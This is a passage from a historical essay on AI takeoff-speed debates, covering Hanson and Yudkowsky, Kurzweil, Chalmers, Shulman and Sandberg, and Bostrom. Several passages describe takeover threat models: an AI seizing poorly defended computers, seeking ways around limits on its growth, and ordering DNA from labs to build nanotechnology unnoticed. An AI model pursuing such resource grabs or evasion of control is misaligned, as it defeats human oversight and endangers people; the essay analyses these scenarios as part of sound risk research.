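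A cycle is a process whose output feeds back into it. Yudkowsky used the Chicago reactor of 1942 here to show how a small addition can push a process past a threshold. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. Each chain of fissions dies out if *k* is below 1, and the reaction keeps growing if *k* is above 1. Fermi calculated that his pile of uranium and graphite would reach *k* = 1 between layers 56 and 57. When his team pulled out the control rod far enough, *k* reached 1.0006, and the fourteen doublings described earlier multiplied the reaction 16,384-fold. At a *k* of 0.9994, only 0.12% lower, the reaction would have levelled off.

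Yudkowsky called the analogy between AI and a nuclear chain reaction inexact, because a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, whereas every neutron can do the same thing as the last one. He still thought it made sense to ask how many further improvements each improvement makes possible on average.

One reader, Tyrrell, thought the story of Fermi's reactor favoured Hanson because, he argued, Fermi had used a powerful model to make a precise prediction, whereas Yudkowsky warned that a surprise might upset Hanson's model but didn't show where the model was wrong. Another reader pointed out that Fermi knew the mechanism and could test it by experiment, while Hanson had fitted a rough trend to a few historical events. Both criticisms are fair. The reactor shows that a smooth process can have a sharp threshold, but neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could calculate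 an equivalent of *k* for an AI.

Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. This was the nearest he came to answering Hanson's point about the thousands of small improvements. Evolution has to find solutions one by one, but a person who understands why a solution works can apply the principle to problems nobody has tried yet. An AI that understood AI in this way might not need most of the small discoveries. Yudkowsky's examples came from mathematics and physics, though, while Hanson was talking about practical tools, which may depend much more on details that people only learn by using them.

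### What counts as recursion

The two men disagreed most stubbornly about recursion. Yudkowsky used the word for a system that improves whatever does the improving, and he gave two examples of programs that had failed to take off. One was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. A programmer can run it on itself. Suppose this makes it 20% faster and it uses the extra time to find more improvements. Under generous assumptions, the second round brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%. The gains then approach a limit of 25%:

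0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + ... = 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25

Each gain is only a fifth as large as the one before, so the process soon runs out.

The other example was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It worked with rules of thumb, including rules for inventing and changing its own rules. For instance, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to extremes. EURISKO designed fleets for a war game called Traveller and became champion without having played a human before. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. But it ran out of useful changes, even though Lenat stepped in to help it discard bad rules.

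Yudkowsky argued that EURISKO did not take off because it lacked insight. One objector pointed out that Lenat had his own theory, which had led him to start Cyc, a project to give a computer a very large store of knowledge. Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc as a waste of Lenat's life and referred readers to several of his earlier posts. EURISKO shows that a program can rewrite its own methods without taking off, but not what it would have needed to take off.

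In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (5 December), Yudkowsky tried to clarify what he meant by strong recursion with an example about saving. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the income. He has used past earnings to increase future earnings, but only once. If he instead reinvests the payments, and then the payments on those, his wealth grows exponentially. To test for strong recursion, Yudkowsky imagined extra money falling from the sky and asked how much it would raise the rate of earning from then on.

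He applied the same test to the chipmaker Intel. Intel's engineers already used computers, so some readers thought that chip progress was recursive. Yudkowsky imagined giving the engineers machines from ten years in the future. He guessed that a doubling that normally took 18 months might take 17, so the feedback was weak. Then he imagined the engineers, and everyone else, running as software on the chips they made. Chips from six doublings in the future would now speed up the whole world by a factor of 64. If *y* is the amount of thinking time that has passed for these people and *t* is time on an ordinary clock, the equation is:

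dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

This is Solomonoff's halving series again, and it goes to infinity at time *C*. Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He meant only to show how different a growth curve can look once the researchers run on their own product. His estimate for today's Intel was also a guess. One commenter objected that engineers could not have simulated the latest chips on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky thought they could have, using large clusters, but admitted that he did not work at Intel and had no figures.

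Hanson argued that calling an AI "recursive" does not show that its growth will accelerate. Many loops in which each factor encourages the next do not accelerate, and if the word is reserved for those that do, nobody knows in advance which AIs will be recursive. He also complained that Yudkowsky's model left out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include. Yudkowsky agreed that feedback need not lead to takeoff. His rule was to take an existing curve of progress over time and make the speed of progress depend on the progress already made, which can produce anything from a long stall to an explosion. Predicting the result therefore requires finding out how much each improvement helps with the next.

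### The "Hard Takeoff" post

In *Hard Takeoff*, posted on 2 December, Yudkowsky argued that an AI using its improvements to improve itself further should either run out of gains quickly or "go FOOM". Passing through what he called the "soft takeoff keyhole" would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. His slogan was that Moore's Law was exponential now, and that it would be very odd if it stayed exponential once the improving computers did the research.

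The keyhole is wider than he suggested, because in the earlier growth equation, dA/dt = kA^r, any *r* between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes. With an *r* of one half, ability starting near zero grows with the square of time. One commenter similarly noted that in ordinary exponential growth, dy/dt = my, the constant *m* can take any value, so there is no natural line between fast and slow, and nobody can say how long a takeoff would last without estimating *m*.

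When another commenter, Phil, pressed him, Yudkowsky explained that he meant a keyhole in human time. He argued that most possible growth rates are far too slow or too fast for people to follow, just as most places in the universe are far too hot or too cold for them. A reader in the same discussion answered that the process would not start at a random speed, because people would do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and even afterwards the AI would depend on the human economy for parts. This is a strong reply because it gives a reason to expect human speeds at the beginning, when people most need time to respond.

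Yudkowsky had other reasons for expecting a jump that did not depend on the keyhole. One was a sudden gain in resources. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds profitable work and rents more. Even if it used the extra power so badly that 10,000 times as much computing made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five. Five years is still a gradual takeoff, so a resource gain of that size would produce a hard takeoff only if it also pushed the AI past a threshold, as extra uranium did for Fermi's reactor. Yudkowsky thought this could happen, because every later improvement would also run on the larger number of machines.

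Another reason was an "overhang", his term for powerful resources that people already had but did not know how to use. A processor of the time could perform two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires about a hundred times a second. If someone worked out how to make a computer think, it might suddenly do high-grade thinking much faster than any human brain. He also expected a jump once an AI could do AI theory well enough to, for instance, rewrite the leading textbook. One reader pointed out that if nothing dramatic happened until then, people might have years or decades of warning.

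Yudkowsky used the same post to argue against Hanson's reliance on large communities. A thousand scientists who read all the papers in a field and talk to one another, he argued, are not the same as one scientist who has read them all and can connect them directly. Four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one person, although a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. People solve big problems in groups because they cannot build a bigger person, and he saw no reason for an AI to have that limit. He criticised those who thought groups were naturally superior, pointing out that nobody had compared a hundred people with one mind fifty times the size of a human's, but he had no measurements of such a mind either.

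He ended by doubting that anyone could calculate the course of a hard takeoff, because sudden gains and bottlenecks would affect it too much.

### One winner or many

Speed alone would not give one project control of the world. Hanson had listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, using companies that make lawnmowers or mobile phones as his example. The lead is larger when success depends on a few crucial design choices than when it depends on many small ones. Trade narrows the lead, since a company that buys parts passes some of its gains on to its suppliers. Common standards and leaks of information also narrow it, because they help rivals copy whatever works.

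By these tests, Hanson thought the risk of a single winner was falling. The form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals, but the gains from farming and industry were shared more widely. He attributed this wider sharing mainly to leaks of information and common standards.

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added more. He argued that even a small lead might matter if an AI could quickly turn its output into more ability. If it seized the unprotected computers on the internet, it could defend them against other AIs. He also thought projects with different values would share less than Engelbart had shared with fellow scientists. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should gain more from an early lead than teams of human toolmakers do.

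Yudkowsky's example of a single winner was the first molecule that could copy itself. Everything now alive descends from that molecule or something like it, and it had nothing to trade with because nothing else was evolving better designs. But a self-improving AI would start in a world full of companies, governments and other AI projects. The comparison supports a local takeoff only if these rivals could resist the AI about as little as nonliving matter could resist the first living things, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether that was so.

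### The live debate and the 2013 report

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an overview page on the discussion site LessWrong, they argued about the same themes as before. The debate brought the argument to an audience in finance, but the full series remained hard to follow. In spring 2012, Luke Muehlhauser asked the writer Kaj Sotala to summarise it, and the summary takes up nearly sixty pages of MIRI's book. Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 in a reply to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

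The most substantial addition was Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which framed the dispute in terms economists could recognise, as a question about returns on investment. Yudkowsky quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had reviewed models of technological speed-up in 2010 and noted the lack of models of an intelligence explosion. Hanson had modelled an economy that could run copies of human minds on computers, but not smarter-than-human minds that could design still smarter ones.

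Yudkowsky asked each side to write down its assumed curve of returns and say which past observations would count against it. This partly answered Hanson's complaint about untested abstractions, but Yudkowsky still rejected Hanson's method of reasoning from supposedly similar past events and wanted to reason from underlying causes.

Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence required exponentially more effort, the later steps towards modern humans should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called his own summary "incredibly oversimplified". It is also unclear how well this evidence applies to engineers or AIs, which search for better designs differently from evolution.

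He also thought an AI would be harder to control than a uranium pile. A control rod stops a reaction because uranium does nothing to push it out, but an AI with goals would look for ways around whatever limited its growth. In his example of an explosion, the AI first improves its software and gets hold of more computers, because neither step has to wait for a new chip factory. Later it learns to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver in 72 hours, and uses the results to start building nanotechnology. Each stage depends, at least at first, on outside laboratories and computers, so the example needs a reason why nobody would notice and stop the AI.

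In *New report*, a post announcing the work, Yudkowsky said he hoped economists would take up the open problems. MIRI set up a mailing list for them, which it intended to keep small and technical. Other readers were already sceptical. *Why AI may not foom*, posted on LessWrong in March 2013, pointed out that a program running at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. It also criticised treating sketchy differential equations as meaningful. The efficiency argument is correct for a program with a fixed task, but it leaves out the possibility that an AI might find a different and much better way of thinking, which is what Yudkowsky meant by insight.

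These arguments still circulated mainly among people who read the same blogs. In November 2012, MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, invited LessWrong readers to discuss that post again as part of a series of reruns, and nobody commented. But the community did remember the debate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a much later post on Astral Codex Ten, compared the debate's status among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits, to that of the Lincoln–Douglas debates.

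### How the two positions have fared

By 2026, the world economy had not begun to double every few weeks, and no AI had gone from nearly powerless to dominant in hours or days. This is weak evidence about who was right, because both men were describing what would happen after a change that has not yet fully happened. Their assumptions about how AI would develop are easier to judge.

In his list of common ground, Hanson named two feasible routes to machine intelligence, hand-written programs and emulations of human brains. He thought emulations would probably come first and would take two to six decades, while Yudkowsky favoured hand-written programs. The leading AI systems of the 2020s came from a third route, neural networks that get their abilities mostly from training on large amounts of data. As the later Astral Codex Ten post noted, machine learning advanced much faster than brain emulation,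 which made Hanson's position less relevant. Advocates of gradual takeoff have since relied more on Paul Christiano's arguments, which do not depend on emulations.

One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* had come much closer in 2008. The commenter expected an AI's core program to be fairly small and already well optimised, with most of the "mind" made up of a vast number of learned connections and numerical values. The AI might improve its core program a little but find its own network too complex to understand. The commenter added that it could still build a better successor, even if it could not easily rewrite itself.

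The time needed to train neural networks is a problem for Yudkowsky's picture of an AI editing its own source code. Developers can improve a network by training a new version, but Chan and colleagues point out that this can take months. Some software changes need no new training, so rapid improvement is still possible, but a takeoff within hours is harder to explain. Yudkowsky also called Moore's Law a "red herring" and expected the right design to matter far more than additional hardware. Computing power has a much larger role in the recent research on feedback loops, both as a cause of progress and as a possible bottleneck.

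Economists have begun to estimate the quantity that Hanson and Yudkowsky could only argue about. In the analogy with Fermi's reactor, the figures from Cunningham and colleagues correspond to a *k* below 1 and rising. This supports Hanson's doubts about a sudden start, but not his belief that a self-improving AI would do no better than UberTool.

The estimate from Chan and colleagues supports neither side as clearly. In the earlier example of ten doublings, it implies that the first five would take about three years and the last five less than ten months. Growth would accelerate, as Yudkowsky expected, but the whole process would take years, so it would pass through the range he had thought too narrow to hit. By the tenth doubling, which would take about a month, people would have much less time to respond than at the start. The estimate applies only after AI has fully automated the research,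 so it does not describe current progress.

People also still disagree about the word "recursion". Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from AI research in which people still do almost all of the work to research in which AI does most of it. By that definition, it has already begun. Yudkowsky's stricter test from 2008 is how much the pace of research would change if the researchers suddenly had much better AI. Cunningham and colleagues are trying to measure something close to this, which is more useful for judging the speed of a takeoff than deciding whether a company's research counts as "recursive".

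## Kurzweil, the Singularity Summits and the first academic studies, 2005–2013

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) introduced the singularity to a far larger public than Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate reached three years later. He described a gradual change, in which computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity would come sixteen years later, in 2045, whereas Yudkowsky thought an AI might complete that change in hours.

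### The calculation behind 2045

Kurzweil based his forecast on his "law of accelerating returns." He argued that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of it to build the next. Any one method eventually levels off, as vacuum tubes did, but he expected another to take over and keep the overall curve smooth. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), a blog post for general readers, quoted his estimate that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at today's rate.

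AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he got from this law to a date:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second. The world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new computers will match all human brains combined.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second. Each year's new computers will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

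Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to reach a billion times human intelligence, because he did not think the changes of the early 2030s would be profound enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why those changes would fall short. A billion is a round number, and nothing in the calculation makes 2045 different in kind from the years around it.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity also depends on computing power per dollar doubling faster and faster. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations for the same money takes thirty doublings. Kurzweil allowed about twelve to fifteen years for them, or one every five or six months. At a steady 18 months per doubling, they would take 45 years, and the singularity would move to the late 2070s.

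Kurzweil knew that fast computers were not enough. He expected researchers to develop the software by studying the brain, and he pointed out that brain scanner resolution and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. But these figures measure data, and understanding of the brain may grow much more slowly. AI Impacts adds that he never expressed software progress in years, so he had not established that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

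Kurzweil's calculation measures growth in the computing power of the whole world. In his forecast, no single system pulls ahead, and people gradually merge with their machines. In a hard takeoff, the pace depends on how well one AI can improve itself, so nobody can predict it from chip prices. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, reports that Kurzweil rejected the idea that the first human-level AI would immediately build more powerful ones. He expected a "ramping up" stage in which the AI extended its knowledge, after which it would become a tool for extending human thought.

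In *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (The Futurist, 2006), J. Storrs Hall objected that Kurzweil "finesses the issue of runaway AI" by assuming that engineers would model machines on human brains and so give them human values. Hall agreed that this would be prudent but thought there was probably a shortcut. Companies already used decision software that no manager understood, and he thought software that made better decisions than the managers, at least for profits, was a very short step away. Hall had found the weak point in Kurzweil's argument, which relied on the brain both for the software and for reassurance about its values. The developers of the leading AI systems of the 2020s did not copy brains.

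Kurzweil also found the slow timetable reassuring. In his later article *Don't fear artificial intelligence*, he kept 2029 as the date for human-level AI and still concluded that "we do have time to devise ethical standards".

His book reached far more people than any mailing list. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations later introduced it as a *New York Times* bestseller, and Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near* records that CBS News, Amazon and the *St Louis Post-Dispatch* listed it among the best books of 2005.

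### Three meanings of "singularity"

In a 2007 blog post for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing several ideas into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps speeding up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive |
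| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Cleverer minds can design still cleverer ones | The feedback runs away and quickly produces superintelligence |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's Law past the first superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 is predicting what Vinge called unpredictable. They are also assuming, contrary to Yudkowsky, that superhuman AI will not speed up chip progress.

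Readers were unlikely to notice this, because all three schools used the same word and expected superhuman intelligence within decades. Popular writers then added their own meanings. The Dish defined the singularity as "the melding of mind with machine". Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* defined it as the moment when AI becomes more intelligent than people, and added that the debate was now about when this would happen. Kurzweil also co-founded Singularity University, which taught business courses. According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the university used the word to mean little more than the disruption when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film.

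Yudkowsky was most annoyed by a fourth meaning, which he thought people picked up from blog posts about newspaper articles. In this version, some "crazy nerds" expect something huge to happen, and the singularity is a religion for geeks. The confusion could turn readers away from the other schools. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* had first read about the singularity in an encyclopedia article full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs. The commenter already believed that people could build AI and that it would have profound effects, but dismissed all of these ideas because of the graphs.

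### The Summits and *IEEE Spectrum*

The Singularity Institute used the same ambiguous word in the name of its public conferences, the Singularity Summits, which it held from 2006 to 2012. The Summits drew in people from outside the movement. An invitation to the 2009 Summit in New York prompted Chalmers to think more about the subject, and Big Think used the upcoming 2011 Summit as an occasion to introduce its readers to a critique by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

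The hard version reached a large technical audience in June 2008, when *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of an international engineering society, published a special issue on the singularity. Its introduction, Glenn Zorpette's *Waiting for the Rapture* (2008), described superintelligent machines going from one generation to the next "in weeks or days rather than decades or years". Vinge went further in his essay. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his scenario, in which a research group tries variations on its general theory until one experiment works and the result transforms the world "in just a matter of hours".

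Vinge thought this possible because of the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which had spread across the internet in minutes in 2003, and because of the comparison with early humans that he had used since 1993. Neither example supports a takeoff within hours. The worm copied itself quickly but did not become more intelligent, and the rise of humans, though fast by evolutionary standards, took many thousands of years.

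The critics in the issue mostly attacked the argument from exponential growth. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, took the singularity to be exponential growth followed to its logical conclusion, and called the story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in a coming singularity and doubted that sheer processing power would solve everything. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford University student project, reports that even Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's Law is named, thought a singularity unlikely ever to occur. These are good objections to Kurzweil's curves, but they matter less to Vinge's scenario, in which the decisive event is a successful experiment and no trend has to continue afterwards.

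Readers' attention was also scattered. In *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, a post on the technology news site Slashdot, jbcarr83 (2008) recommended an article on the problems of nanotechnology. The post drew 483 comments.

The gradual version therefore reached a mass audience first, through a bestseller in 2005, and the hard version followed in a magazine for engineers and on sites such as Gizmodo. The lead is smaller if older and vaguer accounts count, since Vinge's 1993 essay had already appeared in a general magazine and science fiction had been popularising fears of uncontrollable machines for decades. Kurzweil's readers probably didn't often think of his version as gradual either, because he gave the singularity a date, which made it sound as if it would happen all at once.

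### The AAAI panel

In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked it to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". The panel talked by email and phone for months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

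That August, the interim report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", about a "coming singularity", and about large-scale loss of control. The panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the chairs described popular views as running from Kurzweil's utopia at one extreme to the rebellious robots of novels and films at the other. Their description left out Yudkowsky's position that a superintelligence might be disastrous without being rebellious.

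Horvitz and Selman gave no argument or probabilities for the panel's scepticism. They mentioned that AI researchers found the pace of their field somewhat disappointing, which is a reason to expect human-level AI late but little evidence about what would happen afterwards. Some panellists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and to distinguish different kinds. The group nevertheless suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". It is hard to see how the panel could be confident that an intelligence explosion was unlikely when some of its members thought it still needed a better definition.

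Bart Selman, one of the two chairs, later recalled more frankly in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed "too alarmist". Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Nobody had polled the field in 2009, but surveys of expert opinion followed in 2012 and 2013.

Despite the scepticism, Vinge still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future when he spoke at an AI conference in July 2010, and he kept to the dates he had given in 1993 (Vinge, 2010, *The Technological Singularity*).

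### Chalmers's three premises

The AAAI panel had not said which step of the argument it doubted. Chalmers's 2010 paper, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, made it possible to be specific. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

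1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, again within decades.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++ within centuries unless a "defeater" prevents it. He used this word for anything, such as a war or a ban, that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

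Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that no computer program could do what the brain does. Chalmers replied that an AI need not be an ordinary computer and could use whatever processes the brain uses. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, since a system that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

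The second premise depends on people building AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Most programs can be improved. Chalmers gives biological reproduction as an example of a method that is not extendible, because having better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, the route Hanson thought most likely, may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Emulations could still think faster than people and help them find a better method.

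The third premise, Good's argument, rests on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious threat to that thesis. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than people, its successor improves on it by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then levels off about 21% above the human level, a much smaller gap than that between a mouse and a person. Chalmers answered that small differences in ability seem to have large effects on design, since Alan Turing helped to design the computer while an average person designs nothing of importance. The comparison is suggestive, but it concerns what one designer achieved with the help of many earlier ones, so it does not measure how returns change from one generation of machines to the next.

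To support "soon after" in the third premise, Chalmers had to add that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain. He noted that some would say "within days" for this step, but did not argue for so short a time.

Chalmers also addressed the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity. His argument works for any ability that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability, and programming might be one. He left open whether scientific or military ability would rise along with it, but he suspected that enough abilities would rise together to matter.

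He ultimately considered motivation the most likely obstacle, because people or machines might choose not to build the next system. When he discussed a government ban with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power might build such a system first.

Chalmers brought the idea to academic readers whom Yudkowsky and Vinge had not reached. He presented the argument in a public lecture at Oxford in May 2010 and later replied to 26 commentaries on his paper. The main dispute is still the one he identified. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the philosophical case still rests on "undersupported growth assumptions".

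### Unused hardware

Chalmers thought that software was the biggest bottleneck in AI. In October 2010, Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, and Anders Sandberg worked out what that would mean for the speed of a takeoff. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) began with a common argument that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060, because computers as powerful as the brain will be cheap within a few decades and the software will probably follow within another two decades.

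The weak step is the one from hardware to software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about his talk with Shulman, Sandberg (2010) pointed out that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. If AI needs rare insights and slow experiments that have to come one after another, it may arrive long after the hardware is good enough, and the computing power accumulated in the meantime will be available at once. Yudkowsky had called this kind of unexploited resource an "overhang" in 2008, and Shulman and Sandberg tied its size to the date of the breakthrough.

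Suppose the largest project in 2030 can afford just enough computing power to run one human-level AI, and the price of computing power halves every two years. If the software is ready in 2030, the project can run one copy and must wait for better chips to run more. If the software takes until 2050, the project can immediately run 1,024 copies for the same money, or fewer copies at higher speed.

An early singularity should therefore begin at roughly the pace of Moore's Law, while a late one could be sudden. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth. By this reasoning, people who doubted that AI was coming soon had more reason to worry about a hard takeoff if it came at all.

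The argument has a weakness. Sandberg wrote that 10,000 people working for a year probably could not match 1,000 people working for ten years. The same limit should apply to AIs, so a thousand copies of an AI researcher would not do a thousand times as much research. Running fewer copies faster would speed up their thinking, but they would still have to wait for the results of experiments.

Sandberg mentioned slowing Moore's Law as a precaution but asked who would want to do that. He preferred finding ways to bring about a gentler singularity sooner, perhaps through brain emulation. A newer version of the argument doesn't need a long delay. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AIs that improve software quickly enough to gain a great deal from existing chips.

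### Allen's "complexity brake"

Paul Allen took the software problem to a wider public in October 2011 with an article in *MIT Technology Review*, written with Mark Greaves. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that building human-level AI by 2045 would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. Understanding the brain by then would require scientific progress to accelerate massively. Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow instead, because the more neuroscientists learn about the brain, the more variation they find and the harder it gets to understand. They called this the "complexity brake".

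Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was mocking, since he cited only a 2001 essay. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* made the better objection that Allen concentrated too much on replicating human intelligence, and the neural networks of the 2020s bore this out.

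Allen and Kurzweil were arguing about the arrival date, and the blogs that covered their exchange presented it that way. But the brake also matters to takeoff speed. If it only delays the first human-level AI, Sandberg's argument implies that the takeoff will be sharper. If intelligence itself gets harder to improve as researchers learn more, the brake will also slow AIs that do the research, and the takeoff will be gradual.

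In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute wrote a chapter for the academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. They argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and that, if it arrives, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will lead to vastly superhuman AI. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could be enormously beneficial. They avoided detailed stories about the future because a story with many probable steps can still be improbable. For example, ten independent steps that are each 90% likely have only about a 35% chance of all happening.

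This caution made their case easier to defend than Vinge's experiment or Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI ordering DNA by email. It also left the second claim without a time limit, so a reader could accept that claim and still expect the explosion to take decades. The same collection reprinted the AAAI panel's sceptical findings as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012).

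## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014

By 2012, philosophers and researchers had made the case for an intelligence explosion in academic journals and collections, usually without saying how fast it would be. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) treated speed as a separate subject, discussing how long a takeoff might last, what would make it fast, and whether one project would win. Oxford University Press published the book, so scientists and executives could cite it instead of a blog.

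Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, thanked Hanson and Yudkowsky in his acknowledgements. He also thanked people well outside their circle, including the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the astronomer Martin Rees. He had clearly been discussing these ideas with scientists and executives before the book came out, though they did not necessarily agree with him.

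Bostrom also removed much of what had put readers off, so they could take the argument seriously without accepting Kurzweil's graphs or anyone's predicted date. He dropped the word "singularity" because of its "techno-utopian connotations", and he mentioned Hanson's growth arithmetic but put little weight on it. He claimed only that human-level AI seemed somewhat likely this century, not that a breakthrough was near. In the preface, he wrote that many of his points were probably wrong, though he thought ignoring the prospect of superintelligence would be a worse mistake.

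### Slow, moderate and fast

In Bostrom's account, a takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level far beyond the combined abilities of everyone alive in 2014. He divided takeoffs into three categories and asked what people could do in each.

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do |
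|---|---|---|
| Slow | decades or centuries | test different approaches in turn, train experts, organise campaigns, negotiate treaties, build new security systems |
| Moderate | months or years | apply existing systems to the problem, with little time to analyse it or settle difficult disputes |
| Fast | minutes, hours or days | at most, take a few simple actions planned in advance, like opening the "nuclear suitcase" |

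Bostrom thought early preparation mattered most in a fast takeoff, because people would have nothing else to rely on. In a slow one, they would probably discard most of their early plans as better solutions appeared. He thought a moderate takeoff might be the most turbulent. If cheap digital workers flooded the labour market over a few years, laid-off workers might force governments to raise benefits, but the relief would last only if it became part of permanent institutions. Small groups might gain unusual influence, and a project might keep its progress secret.

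Bostrom's "fast" takeoff is close to the older "hard" takeoff, which Yudkowsky and Vinge had measured in hours or days. But his "slow" takeoff is longer than Vinge's "soft" one. It lasts decades at least, while Vinge's lasts years, so a five-year takeoff is soft for Vinge and moderate for Bostrom. Bostrom's terms also refer only to duration, while "hard" had come to imply a single self-improving AI as well on the mailing lists. Bostrom noted that how much of the world economy takes part in a takeoff is a separate question.

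The terminology remained inconsistent. Bostrom added "weeks" to the fast band in his next chapter. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing on the website of Bostrom's institute, used only two bands, with "fast" covering months, weeks or days and "slow" covering years or decades, so they would call a six-month takeoff fast where Bostrom's book calls it moderate. Others kept the terms Bostrom had replaced. One section of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* is a reply to his arguments for a "hard takeoff".

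### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom summarised what determines the speed in one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

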